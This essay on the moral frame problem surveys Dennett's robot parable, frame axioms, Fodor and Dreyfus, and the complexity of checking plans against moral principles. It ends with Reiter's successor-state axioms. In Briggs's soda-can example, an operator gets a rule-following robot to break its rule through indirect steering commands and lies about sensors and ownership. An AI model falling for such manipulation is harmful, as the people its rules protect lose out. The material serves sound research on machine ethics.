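# The moral frame problem: how a rule-following machine could know what is morally relevant

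## The frame problem in logic and in philosophy

The moral frame problem is the problem of how an agent can find the facts and effects that matter morally without searching endlessly. It grew out of the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while trying to make a machine reason about its actions in formal logic. From the late 1970s onward, philosophers widened the puzzle to ask how any intelligent agent manages to consider what bears on a decision and leave out everything else. Some have since used it to argue that no set of exceptionless rules can capture morality.

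That argument has practical weight in machine ethics, which studies whether and how artificial systems can take moral considerations into account. Some researchers in the field try to build such systems, for instance a care robot that has to decide how often to remind a patient about a medicine and when to inform the family. One obvious design is a *rule-following machine*, which decides by applying explicitly stored moral rules to a stored description of its situation. The description consists of sentences or something close to sentences ("the patient took a tablet at noon", "the cup is in the cupboard"). The machine has to keep that description true while it moves about and changes things. The frame problem begins with this task, before the machine applies any moral rule.

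### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) introduced the wider problem in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out, and pulls it. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this fact in its memory but doesn't infer that the bomb will come out with the battery.

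The designers' next model, R1D1, deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. In the same room, it proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. It has just started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels when the bomb explodes. R1D1's deductions are all true, but it fails because it tries to derive every implication of its plan, and the implications are endless.

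So the designers teach a third robot, R2D1, to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones and ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the door and does nothing. When they shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, adding each irrelevant one it finds to a list of things to ignore. Then the bomb goes off. R2D1 must derive and judge each implication before listing it, so it does all of R1D1's work and also has to maintain the list.

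The joke about R2D1 rests on a technical point that Dennett takes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In a system that works by deduction, adding axioms can permit new conclusions but never removes old ones. If a designer adds axioms about relevance, the system can still prove all the unwanted theorems, and it can now also prove that they are irrelevant. The robot needs to ignore most of what it knows, and giving it more knowledge does not make it do that.

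Dennett argues that knowing more about the world would not solve the robots' problem. He supposes that R1D1 has perfect knowledge of the probabilities of all the detectable effects of its actions. It then believes that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997, along with a huge number of other things. Only the belief about the bomb is useful, and R1D1 cannot identify it from the probabilities.

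Dennett concludes that the frame problem is different from the problem of induction, which asks what justifies our expectations about things we have not yet observed. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction, a view that remains highly controversial, according to *The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The elephant example looks like a good answer to Fetzer, since every expectation in it is already justified and the robot still has no way to find the one it needs in time.

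Dennett thought this problem extended beyond robots. He asks how he manages to make a midnight snack. He has to know, in some sense of "know", that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, that friction will hold the turkey between the slices of bread, and that the hand holding the jar cannot also spread the mayonnaise. He never thinks about any of this, yet he would change his plan at once if someone told him the turkey was poisoned. Introspection does not reveal how much information such a plan depends on. A programmer who starts with an empty computer has to put all of that information in and then make sure the computer retrieves the right piece at the right moment.

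### Frame axioms

McCarthy and Hayes meant something much narrower by the frame problem in 1969. They worked in the situation calculus, a logical language that treats the world as a series of snapshots, called situations, and an action as a step from one snapshot to the next. One of their exercises was to prove that a person could get into conversation with someone by looking up the number in the telephone book and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

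The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is easier to follow, as it needs only two actions, painting and moving. One formula describes what each of them does:

- After Paint(x, c), Colour(x, c) holds.
- After Move(x, p), Position(x, p) holds.

An object A is red and stands in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. We would naturally conclude that A is now blue and in the garden. Position(A, Garden) follows from the formula for moving, but Colour(A, Blue) does not follow from the two formulas. It was true just after the painting, but neither formula specifies how moving an object affects its colour. Both formulas would still be true in a world where carrying an object outdoors turned it red again. A deduction is valid only if its conclusion is true in every world where the premises are true, so we cannot deduce that A is still blue.

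The straightforward repair is to write down what each action does *not* do:

- If Colour(x, c) holds before Move(x, p), it holds afterwards.
- If Position(x, p) holds before Paint(x, c), it holds afterwards.

McCarthy and Hayes called such statements *frame axioms*. The axiom about colour supplies the premise missing from the example. The axiom about position isn't needed there, because the move determines where A ends up, but it would be needed if the painting came last.

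Two extra lines are easy to write, but the number needed grows quickly with the size of the domain. M actions and N properties form M × N action-property pairs, and since most actions leave most properties unchanged, nearly every pair needs its own frame axiom. A small domain with 20 actions and 50 properties has 1,000 pairs. If each action changes two properties, the designer needs 40 statements to describe the changes and 960 frame axioms to describe what stays the same. Adding another action requires about 48 more frame axioms, nearly all of them stating things nobody would think to mention.

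A designer cannot save labour with a sweeping axiom such as "blue things stay blue", because, as Dennett points out, it is false as soon as the domain includes the action of painting something red. The designer cannot leave frame axioms out either, because plans depend on them. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) gives the example of a robot that has to put block A on block C when block B is sitting on A. The robot can prove that taking B off leaves A free. It must also prove that C, which had nothing on it at the start, still has nothing on it, and it cannot do so without a frame axiom. Even that axiom is true only in some surroundings, and would be false if lifting B tipped another block onto C.

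For logicians, the frame problem is how to describe in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Researchers wanted to state once, as a general presumption, that an action leaves a property as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. They call this the common-sense law of inertia. Its list of exceptions is open-ended. For example, moving an object into a pot of paint does change its colour. Classical logic cannot accommodate such a presumption, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. Much of the work on non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can do so, went into finding ways to express such presumptions.

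### From writing facts down to finding the relevant ones

Even if logicians find a concise way to state that most things stay the same when an action is performed, a robot that uses this description may still be slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. Its database contains the cup's position, the temperature of the room, the configuration of its own arms, today's date, the colour of the teapot and much else. The cup has moved, so the robot must revise that entry. It could check whether every other entry needs revising too, but it would have to do so each time it turned a motor, and with anything like a human stock of knowledge it would have a very large number of entries to check. The AI researcher Drew McDermott in 1987 treated this computational problem, how to work out what an action changes without checking everything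 it doesn't, as a separate aspect of the frame problem.

Most classical programs deal with the problem by what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program changes the entries that the action is known to affect and leaves the rest unchanged. This is fast, and in a simple enough world it is also safe. Dennett mentions Shakey, an early robot at the research institute SRI, whose surroundings were so bare that it could consider every frame axiom. In a more complicated world, the strategy can miss side effects. If the robot moves a teacup with a spoon in it and updates only the cup's position, it will have a false belief about where the spoon is. If the definition of "carry the plate to the table" mentions only the plate, the program will still list Dennett's turkey as being in the kitchen. R1 lost its battery in the same way, because it did not infer that its action would move the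 bomb too.

One could add the spoon, the turkey and the bomb to the relevant definitions, and more systematic methods exist for deriving such indirect effects. Philosophers, however, worry about how the robot could ever tell that it had reconsidered every fact that needed reconsidering. This is the *relevance problem* of how an agent can use only what is relevant without first examining everything that is not. Unlike the logical and computational problems, it is not directly addressed by concise notation or fast hardware, because a machine can store its facts economically and search them instantly but still look up the wrong ones.

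A designer cannot mark the relevant facts in advance, because relevance shifts with the task and the surroundings. When the robot takes the cup out to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup. When it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf under the cup matters instead. Gryz makes the same point with Dennett's room. If the battery had been on the floor, the bomb on the wagon would have had no bearing on the plan to pick the battery up. If it had been −100 °C outside, cold enough, according to Gryz, to freeze the bomb, pulling out the wagon would have been safe. The weather would then have been the most important fact, though no designer would have thought to include it.

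### Fodor's Hamlet and Dreyfus's regress

The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor explained why such examples are so easy to invent. Any belief may turn out to bear on any question, a property he called *isotropy*. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, contrasts thinking with perception, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length, so the visual system evidently has no access to that knowledge. It works from a small store of its own, and Fodor calls such a system "encapsulated". Encapsulation keeps perception from using some relevant knowledge, but it also removes the need to work out what to consult. Thinking is not encapsulated. On Fodor's account, it resembles scientific discovery in bringing together information from domains that seem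 unrelated.

If anything might matter, an agent working out the consequences of an act has no obvious place to stop. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and said that the frame problem is Hamlet's problem as an engineer sees it. He also argued that inertia itself takes relevance for granted. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Turning the refrigerator off then changes a property of every particle in the universe, and it is no longer true that most actions leave most things as they were. The presumption of no change works only if someone has chosen a sensible list of properties. Gryz replies that the point can be made without silly properties. The positions of elementary particles change all the time, and we ignore them because they are irrelevant to almost anything we do. This seems right, and if it is, the fridgeon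 is a more exotic form of the relevance problem.

One reply to Fodor is that a search can be both wide and quick. A web search engine finds every page that contains both "banana" and "mandolin", out of billions, in a fraction of a second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but points out that it misses the difficulty, because somebody has to type in the two words. The puzzle is how a system could work out for itself that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task.

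The classical AI researcher may answer that the situation settles what is relevant, so the machine needs only rules linking types of situation to types of fact. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, argued that this leads to a regress. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler 2008) quotes his example of a program that has to recognise two dots in a picture as eyes. To do that, it must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have separated features such as shape and hair from shadows and highlights, and those features stand out only in a wider setting where one expects faces, such as a domestic scene. But the program must recognise the domestic scene too, by features that show it to be social rather than meteorological, so that it attends to the people and not the clouds. At each step the program needs a wider context to determine which features are relevant,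 and it can identify that context only by picking out the context's own relevant features.

Wheeler finds the same regress in the proposal to give a machine heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the search. The machine has to choose the heuristic that suits the case, and it would seem to need another heuristic to do that. He adds a difficulty from Terence Horgan and John Tienson, which is that a system cannot judge whether an item in its memory is relevant until it has retrieved it. If the system has to retrieve items in order to judge them, it has the same problem as R2D1.

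People also overlook consequences that they had all the information to foresee, as beginners at chess do, and McDermott thought that a machine should be allowed the same failings. His point answers the demand that a robot be certain it has missed nothing, but it does less to solve the relevance problem, because people's successes still need explaining. Wheeler presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If the limits on a search depend on the context, the machine must determine which limits fit the current context. If the limits are the same in every context, there is no reason to expect them to exclude the irrelevant facts and keep the relevant ones.

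The regress argument assumes that a system always picks out what is relevant by consulting a stored rule. McCarthy rejected a similar assumption about logic in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), a set of notes on Dennett's paper. He brings up the old dialogue in which a tortoise asks Achilles to justify a step of inference, then to justify the justification, and so on for ever. McCarthy says Achilles should have told the tortoise at the start that, whatever justifications he could give, he used the rule because of the way he was built. McCarthy was writing about inference, but his answer also applies to relevance to some extent. A machine may be built so that certain facts come up in certain circumstances without a further rule, which stops the regress but doesn't ensure that those facts are the right ones. Dennett also says that the trouble does not lie in explicit rule-following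 as such, and that the real task is to design a system that reliably ignores what it ought to ignore in a wide variety of circumstances. Dreyfus's argument is therefore strong against a machine that has to settle every question of relevance by looking up a rule, but much weaker against machines in general.

According to Gryz, Dreyfus considered the frame problem a pseudo-problem that arises only for those who model the mind as a manipulator of symbols, and that will disappear once that model is abandoned. Dennett, by contrast, held that everyone who wants to explain how thinking works faces the problem, and that AI researchers deserve the credit for discovering it.

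### The quarrel over the name

Many AI researchers disliked this use of their term. Dennett knew he was taking it over and apologised to McCarthy and Hayes. He argued that solutions to the narrow problem might only move the difficulty elsewhere, in which case the name should go to the difficulty that remained. Hayes called the broad version "the whole pudding" and had little patience with philosophers' treatment of it, writing in 1987 that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas".

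McCarthy was milder, and in his notes he agreed with almost all of the later part of Dennett's paper. He objected strongly only to the mayonnaise in its turkey sandwich example. But he wanted to keep "frame problem" for the narrow question and find a more descriptive name for the general one. Dennett had described frame axioms as covering the general effects of actions too, and McCarthy reminded him that they specify what does *not* change. McCarthy thought Dennett was really concerned with how to express the facts about the consequences of actions and events, and that McDermott's term for this, the "prediction problem", was a good name.

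The name suits R1's failure to predict where the bomb would go, but it fits the relevance problem less well. The version of R1D1 with perfect probabilities has predicted everything correctly and still cannot find the prediction that matters. Fodor's version of the problem is not specifically about action, since new information can upset old beliefs whether or not anyone has done anything. Wheeler would widen the problem further, arguing that knowing what to do depends on context as much as knowing what to believe does.

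The dispute over the word matters because it determines whether the frame problem counts as solved. McCarthy wrote in 1985 that non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. That was somewhat premature, as several awkward cases were still to come, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the logical problem as "more-or-less solved", with a number of solutions that are good enough for logic-based AI research. Gryz was not convinced. He asked in 2013 why, if the problem had really been solved, the thinking machines it had been holding up had not appeared. He suspected that researchers had lost faith in a logical solution. His question treats the logical problem and the relevance problem as one. A satisfactory logic of inertia could exist without any thinking machines if logic was never the main obstacle to building them.

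There is no comparable agreement on the relevance problem. Wheeler wrote in 2008 that nobody had ever solved it and that people had perhaps just got bored with reading and writing about it. The logicians' success does not settle it. A robot with a perfect law of inertia can assume, without proof, that the walls will keep their colour when it pulls out the wagon, and with a good account of indirect effects it can also derive that the bomb will come out with the wagon. But it can just as well derive that the wagon's left front wheel will end up in the corridor, so it still needs a way to consider the bomb before such irrelevant consequences.

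## How the problem arises for moral rules

Dennett's robots lacked a guide to which effects of their actions were relevant, and a moral rule provides only part of one. Under a rule against endangering people, an effect is relevant if it endangers someone, so the colour of the walls and the turning of the wheels are irrelevant. But a robot has to know which effects endanger people before it can ignore the rest, and the rule doesn't contain that information.

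The *moral frame problem* is the relevance problem applied to moral decisions. Fodor, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wondered how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has begun a course of action. The moral version arises earlier, while the robot is still working out whether it is allowed to act. Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, uses the name for a difficulty facing both Kantian and utilitarian machines. Wendell Wallach (2007), a bioethics scholar at Yale, had made a similar claim in a lecture about "top-down" approaches, which build a machine around an ethical theory or a set of rules. He thought perhaps the biggest issue with these approaches was that they "all suffer from versions of the frame problem".

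A machine that follows moral rules must recognize two kinds of relevance. Suppose a care robot has the rule "If the patient misses two doses in a row, inform her son." The robot's dispenser shows two missed doses, but the patient has taken her tablets from an old packet in her handbag. The packet is *factually relevant*, because it settles whether the condition of a stored rule holds. Now suppose she really has missed two doses, and she has begged the robot not to tell her son, who bullies her about her health. Her plea is *normatively relevant*, because it counts against telling him whether or not any stored rule mentions it. A designer could add a rule for patients who object, but that rule could give the wrong result when a patient objects only because she is confused.

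A machine that overlooks the packet misapplies its own rule, and a designer who compared its behaviour with the rule would eventually notice. The same comparison would not reveal that a machine had overlooked the plea, because that machine applies its rule correctly and still does the wrong thing.

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, reaches much the same division by way of computer science. An instruction of the form "if X, do Y" works only if the situation really is X and doing Y is appropriate in every such situation. When both conditions hold, the machine can look up the right act in a fixed number of steps, however complicated morality may be. This speed is a little misleading, because someone must already have gathered all the knowledge that makes the instructions reliable.

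Three other difficulties are easy to confuse with the moral frame problem. The first is faulty perception, where the machine looks for the right fact but gets it wrong, as when a camera registers a red object as green. The second is a clash between duties, where the machine may have found every relevant fact and still have no act that all its duties permit. The third is ignorance of the far future, which would limit even an agent that knew what to look for, because nobody can know now what an act will lead to in a thousand years.

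### A robot and some soda cans

Machine ethics research in the early 2010s mostly took factual relevance for granted. Gordon Briggs wrote in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) that the proposed systems all assumed the robot already had answers to questions such as whether a soldier was surrendering. He invented a robot called M1 to show how much this assumption hides.

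M1 is in a room with several towers of soda cans in different colours. It knows that the red tower belongs to someone who is away and that the others belong to its operator. Its only moral rule forbids it to topple any tower that its operator does not own. Briggs chose this trivial rule over a ban on harming humans because a programmer can write a perfect ethical reasoner for the tower rule with almost no effort. Anything M1 does wrong must therefore come from how it prepares the reasoner's input.

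M1 refuses when the operator orders it to knock down the red tower. But it also obeys commands to go straight, turn left, turn right and go backwards. The operator steers it until it faces the red tower, then tells it to go straight, and M1 drives into the cans. M1 makes the same mistake that R1 made with the bomb, because the command did not mention a tower and M1 cannot infer that driving forward will knock one down.

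The obvious repair is to add an inference rule that going straight with a tower directly ahead will destroy the tower. An operator who wants the red tower destroyed can then look for a case the rule doesn't cover, such as when the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower will topple into it. Each case needs a further rule, and Briggs expects the programmer's task to become a nightmare once M1 can also move towers, throw objects and repaint things. Repainting is especially awkward because M1 identifies owners by colour. If the absent person's tower is painted green, M1 will classify it as the operator's unless it has a rule that painting a tower does not change who owns it. That rule is a frame axiom, and without it M1 will get the morality of the next command wrong.

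Even if the programmers managed to write down every inference rule that could matter, M1 would repeat the faults of R1D1 and R2D1. Before each movement, it would have to work through all the ways the command might be a trick, and dismissing the harmless possibilities one at a time wouldn't make it any faster. Briggs imagines a robotic weapon that computes millions of ways its operators might be misusing it when it should be defending them against an attack. He worries that decision-makers who saw such paralysis would leave out the ethical software.

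Briggs discusses two devices that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots. One lets a human operator override the ethical software after entering credentials, so that others can later review who did it. Arkin intended it for cases in which the software misjudges an act, but Briggs points out that it would also get a robot out of its paralysis. The override would be of little use to M1, whose operator is the person trying to trick it. Arkin's other device is a counter that represents guilt. Whenever the robot learns that it has acted unethically, the counter goes up and the robot behaves more cautiously, without identifying which circumstance or rule was at fault. This takes little computation, but it changes the robot's behavior only after the robot has done something wrong, such as knocking over a tower.

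The operator can also lie. Briggs describes a version of the robot that believes everything it hears, and so destroys the red tower when the operator claims that its sensor is broken and the tower is really green. The next version trusts its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower. A third version stops believing an operator who has given one forbidden order. Nobody can fool this version, but it is useless to honest people who forgot which tower was which, because they cannot explain their mistake to it. Briggs infers that a moral robot must also be able to work out what the people around it believe and intend. The claimed gift also shows that even M1's one rule depends on facts outside the room, since ownership can change through a conversation in another building.

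Briggs concludes that a perfect ethical reasoner would not be enough to make a robot behave ethically, because the robot would still have to translate its perceptions and general knowledge into the reasoner's input, and the reasoner cannot correct errors in that input. This seems right, but it covers only half of the problem. M1's reasoner is perfect because Briggs stipulates that the ethics of the room consist of one rule, so a failure of normative relevance cannot occur. If a toddler were sitting behind one of the operator's own towers, M1 might well detect the toddler and would still knock the tower over on command, because the tower belongs to the operator and M1 has no rule about toddlers.

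### What a machine must check under different rules

M1's rule gives it less to look for than most moral rules would, because it concerns only one kind of effect. To refuse a command, M1 needs to find just one way in which it would bring down someone else's tower, but to accept a command, it has to rule out every such way. How many ways a machine must rule out depends on its surroundings and on what it can do. Stenseke observes that "do not harm others" translates fairly easily into avoiding collisions for a self-driving vehicle. The rule has no such translation for a social robot in a classroom, where harm can come about in endlessly many ways, and the surest way for a machine to obey the rule may be to do nothing.

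Some other rules take far more computation to apply. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) worked out how hard it is to check a finished plan against several ethical principles. They describe a situation by finite sets of variables and actions, and assume that a person has given each action and each fact a numerical moral value. One of the principles, the "Asimovian" principle, comes from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to cause harm or let it happen.

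| Principle | A plan passes if | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Act-based (deontological) | none of its actions has a negative value | time proportional to the plan's length |
| Do no harm | the final state contains no harm that leaving out some of the plan's actions would have prevented | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | the final state contains no harm that some other plan would have prevented | PSPACE-complete |
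| Utilitarian | no other state the agent could have reached has a higher total value | PSPACE-complete |

For a co-NP-complete problem, the number of steps that every known method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and most computer scientists believe they are harder. The do-no-harm principle is hard to check because harm can have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a household robot props open the front gate and the back gate, and the dog escapes. Leaving out either action alone would not have kept the dog in, but leaving out both would have. The machine may therefore have to consider combinations of actions to leave out, and a plan with 20 actions has more than a million of these.

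A utilitarian machine has to compare its plan with every alternative and consider every effect of each that makes anyone better or worse off. Stenseke calculates how many combinations of actions the machine would still have to evaluate if an oracle instantly supplied the value of any outcome. With four possible actions, there are 15 combinations, or 64 if order matters. With ten, the same formulas give 1,023 and 9,864,100. Real machines have no oracle, and Wallach writes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that they would need extensive knowledge of the world, of human psychology and of the effects of actions.

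Act-based rules need much less computation in this comparison because a person has already labelled the actions, so the results alone don't show that designers should choose them. Lindner and colleagues illustrate their method with the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Their model has four variables, for the one man, the five men, the tram and the lever. In a second version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a bridge. The act-based principle rules this out immediately because the modellers gave pushing a value of −1. If they had left the value at zero, the machine would have classed the plan as permissible.

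The modeller's choices also affect the do-no-harm principle. The principle applies only to the final state, so a plan that injures someone and later heals the injury can pass. Lindner and colleagues point out that a modeller who objects to this can add a fact that becomes true when the injury happens and stays true. But the modeller must first realise that temporary injuries matter. The difficulties in the table therefore remain after a person has decided which facts to include and how much value to give each, and those decisions are most of the moral frame problem.

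Some moralities consist of a list of duties, such as keeping promises, repaying kindness and avoiding harm. A machine with such a list cannot stop at the first duty that bears on an act, because another duty may outweigh it. Keeping track of the scores is easy, since ten acts and seven duties need only 70, but working out each score is much harder. To score an act for promise-keeping, the machine has to find every promise the act might break, including implicit ones. If the list includes a general duty to do good, the machine has to search as widely as a utilitarian machine would.

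Under Kant's test, an agent considers whether it could will that everyone act on its maxim, the principle on which it proposes to act. A machine applying the test need not add up effects, but it has difficulty describing its act. A care robot might tell a confused patient that her tablet is a sweet. Its maxim might be "lie whenever it is useful", which fails the test, because if everybody did so nobody would believe anyone. Its maxim might also be "mislead patients who cannot understand their treatment, if they would otherwise refuse medicine they need", which is harder to reject. A maxim with enough detail fits only one occasion, and everyone could adopt it without contradiction. So the robot has to know which features of its act belong in the description before it can apply the test. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, the philosopher Thomas Powers raises a related worry, that a machine's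 consistency test may be vacuous because it forbids only maxims that are obviously contradictory.

The Golden Rule requires the least computation of these general principles if the agent consults only its own preferences. But it then gives absurd results. For example, a judge who would hate to go to prison would be forbidden to send anyone there. The agent could consult everyone's preferences instead. For two possible acts, five preferences per person and a world population of eight billion, Stenseke counts 80 billion computations. A computer can do that many quite quickly, but finding out what eight billion people prefer, and how each act would affect them, is much harder.

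### The argument in five steps

These cases suggest a general argument against the idea that a machine could act morally by following rules and doing nothing else.

1. A rule guides an agent only if the agent recognises that the rule's condition holds.
2. No bounded list of facts settles whether the condition holds.
3. A finite agent cannot check everything.
4. So the agent needs a test of relevance to select what it checks.
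5. If the test is a rule, the problem returns, because the agent must recognise when that rule applies. If the test is not a rule, then rules are not doing all the work.

The argument as it stands concerns factual relevance. A version for normative relevance would start from the claim that following a rule is right only if nothing the rule omits matters more in the case at hand. The rest of the argument would proceed in the same way because, here too, no bounded list of facts seems to settle whether this condition is met.

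The argument depends mostly on premise (2). M1 may know that the tower ahead is red, that red towers belong to the absent owner and that nothing stands in between. It seems to follow that going straight would break the rule, but the tower might be behind a sheet of glass, or the owner might have sold it to the operator that morning. One can keep adding such facts, and each can reverse the answer.

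The word "settles" is ambiguous, however. If it means "guarantees", premise (2) is very plausible, but premise (1) is true only if "recognises" means "is certain", and nobody needs certainty to follow a rule. People keep promises without first proving that they made them. If "settles" means "gives good enough reason to believe", premise (1) becomes reasonable but premise (2) becomes doubtful, because a short list of facts often does give good enough reason. A weaker form of the argument can survive this objection. A short list gives good reason only if it contains the right facts, so the agent still needs some way to arrive at that list rather than an equally short list of irrelevant facts.

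Several replies attack premise (2). Logicians who work on side effects give the machine a closed description of its world, in which anything not stated or derivable counts as false. Within such a description, a bounded list does settle the matter. Engineers who restrict a machine to a narrow task hope that facts that could reverse its answer will rarely come up. Those who favour default rules lower the standard by letting the machine assume a condition holds until it learns of an exception. The logicians' reply works better for factual relevance than for normative relevance. A machine can treat an unmentioned sheet of glass as absent and usually be right, but leaving the toddler out of the description does not make it permissible to knock a tower onto her.

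Hardly anyone disputes premise (3). A machine that evaluated a billion combinations of actions every second would need about 13 days to check every combination of 50 actions, and about 37 years for 60. Every ten additional actions multiply the time by roughly a thousand, so a faster computer does not help much.

Defenders of stopping rules dispute the step to (4). An agent can end its search without testing anything for relevance, for instance by acting on the best option it has found when its time runs out. This gets the robot out of the room before the bomb explodes. But whether it has considered the bomb by then depends on the order in which it considered things, and the stopping rule doesn't explain how it would find a good order.

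Premise (5) is a dilemma, and people have challenged it on both sides. Some moral philosophers hold that upbringing supplies rules of moral salience, which determine what a person notices. She does not look these rules up, so she needs no further rule to tell her when to apply them. If so, a test of relevance can be a rule without starting a regress, much as McCarthy thought that Achilles, in the dialogue with the tortoise, could use a rule of inference without justifying it first. This reply is less convincing if, as holists about reasons believe, the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Researchers who train neural networks can accept the other side of the dilemma. Their systems pick out what is relevant without consulting a stored rule of relevance, and the researchers hardly mind if rules alone are not enough, but they do have to show that such a system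 picks out the right things.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for two broader claims, that exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematise morality and that people can master morality without such a system. Their wording is cautious, and the five steps do not support anything stronger. Premise (1) is about what it takes for a rule to guide an agent. Many philosophers distinguish a decision procedure, which an agent can use to choose, from a criterion of what makes acts right. A defender of moral principles can therefore reply that premise (1) applies only to decision procedures, and that a complete criterion might exist even if no agent could gather enough facts to apply it.

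## Side effects: working out what an act brings about

Premise (2) of the argument was that no bounded list of facts settles whether the condition of a moral rule holds. Logicians have a method that produces such a list, at least for factual relevance. A machine using it starts from the moral rule and works backwards, looking up only the facts on which the rule's condition depends. Dennett's R1D1 instead started from its plan and derived consequences whether or not they were relevant.

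### Tracing a rule back through a plan

The method relies on a solution to the logical frame problem that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1991. Earlier systems assumed as little change as possible, which can fail badly. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, describe the best-known failure, the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. After the gun is loaded, we expect one change, the person's death. But if the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and the person lives, that is also only one change. Minimizing change does not rule out either outcome, so a machine with a rule against killing could not conclude that the plan breaks it.

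Reiter's idea was to write one axiom for each property that can change, covering everything that can change it. Under such a *successor-state axiom*, a property holds after an act if and only if the act made it true, or it was true already and the act did not make it false. In the room with the soda cans from Briggs's example, nobody builds towers, so only the second half matters:

- Standing(x) holds after an act if and only if Standing(x) held before it and the act did not topple x.

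The robot M1 topples a tower by going straight when the tower is directly ahead. "Directly ahead" can change as well, so it needs its own axiom:

- Ahead(x) holds after an act if and only if the act was a left turn with x on the left, a right turn with x on the right, or something other than a turn with x already ahead.

Successor-state axioms make frame axioms unnecessary, because each one already covers the actions that do not change its property. A domain with 20 actions and 50 properties needs 50 successor-state axioms instead of 960 frame axioms.

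The designer can now write M1's moral rule with the same predicate. A plan breaks the rule if some tower that the operator does not own is standing before the plan and not standing after it. Suppose the red tower is on M1's left, and the operator orders M1 to turn left and then go straight. M1 replaces each question about the future with questions about one step earlier, a procedure that logicians call *regression*:

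1. The red tower stands after both acts if and only if, after the left turn, it is standing and is not ahead.
2. A left turn topples nothing, so the tower is standing after the turn if and only if it is standing now.
3. The tower is ahead after the turn if and only if it is on the left now.
4. So the red tower survives the plan if and only if it is standing now and is not on M1's left.

M1 looks up two facts, finds the tower on its left and refuses. If the operator gives the orders one at a time, M1 refuses the second, because the tower is then directly ahead. M1's memory may also contain axioms about the colour of the walls and the turning of its wheels, but the axioms for Standing and Ahead mention neither, so M1 never consults them. Unlike R2D1, it doesn't have to list them as things to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objected to the comparison with search engines on the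 grounds that somebody has to type in the search words, but here the moral rule supplies them.

The search can still become long, because one question about a later step may turn into several about the step before it. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) notes that regression may cause an exponential blowup. If each question turned into two at every step, a 20-step plan would end in over a million questions. For short plans in a simple room, though, premise (2) looks false, because two facts are enough to determine whether M1 would break its rule.

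Reiter's axioms settle what an act brings about only if they are complete. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque explain in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* that Reiter derives each axiom from a list of the ways acts can change a property, and assumes the list is complete. In their example, an object is broken after an act if and only if a robot dropped it while it was fragile, a bomb exploded next to it, or it was already broken and no robot repaired it. A machine with this axiom can prove that hitting an intact vase with a hammer will not break it. The proof is valid, but the axiom is false wherever a hammer can be used to break things.

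A rule against harming people would need a far longer axiom than a rule about towers. *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) notes that a successor-state axiom can become very long when thousands or millions of actions can influence a property. With Reiter's solution, the designer doesn't have to list what acts leave unchanged, but still has to know everything those acts change.

### When one tower falls into another

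Some of those changes are indirect. Suppose the operator's green tower stands between M1 and the red tower, close enough to the red tower to fall into it. The operator orders M1 to go straight. The tower directly ahead is the green one, so the axioms imply that the red tower will survive and that the order is permissible. M1 drives into the green tower, which falls and knocks down the red one.

M1 has run into the *ramification problem*, the problem of deriving an action's indirect effects. Bacchus and colleagues set it aside in their version of Reiter's solution by assuming that no general constraints link the properties of things, because such constraints can imply effects that nobody has listed. A designer could repair the axiom for Standing by adding that an act also topples x if it topples a tower within reach of x. But a falling tower can also spill a drink or frighten a cat, and the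 axioms for those properties would need similar clauses.

Writing a law once and having the machine apply it after every act takes less work than describing every effect of each act. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a light that is on only when two switches are both up or both down. An act changes the position of a switch, and the machine then uses the law to work out whether the light is on. They also warn against treating rules about effects as ordinary implications, because "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A". If "when the gun is loaded, shooting leaves the person dead" were an ordinary implication, it would be equivalent to a rule that shooting a living person unloads the gun.

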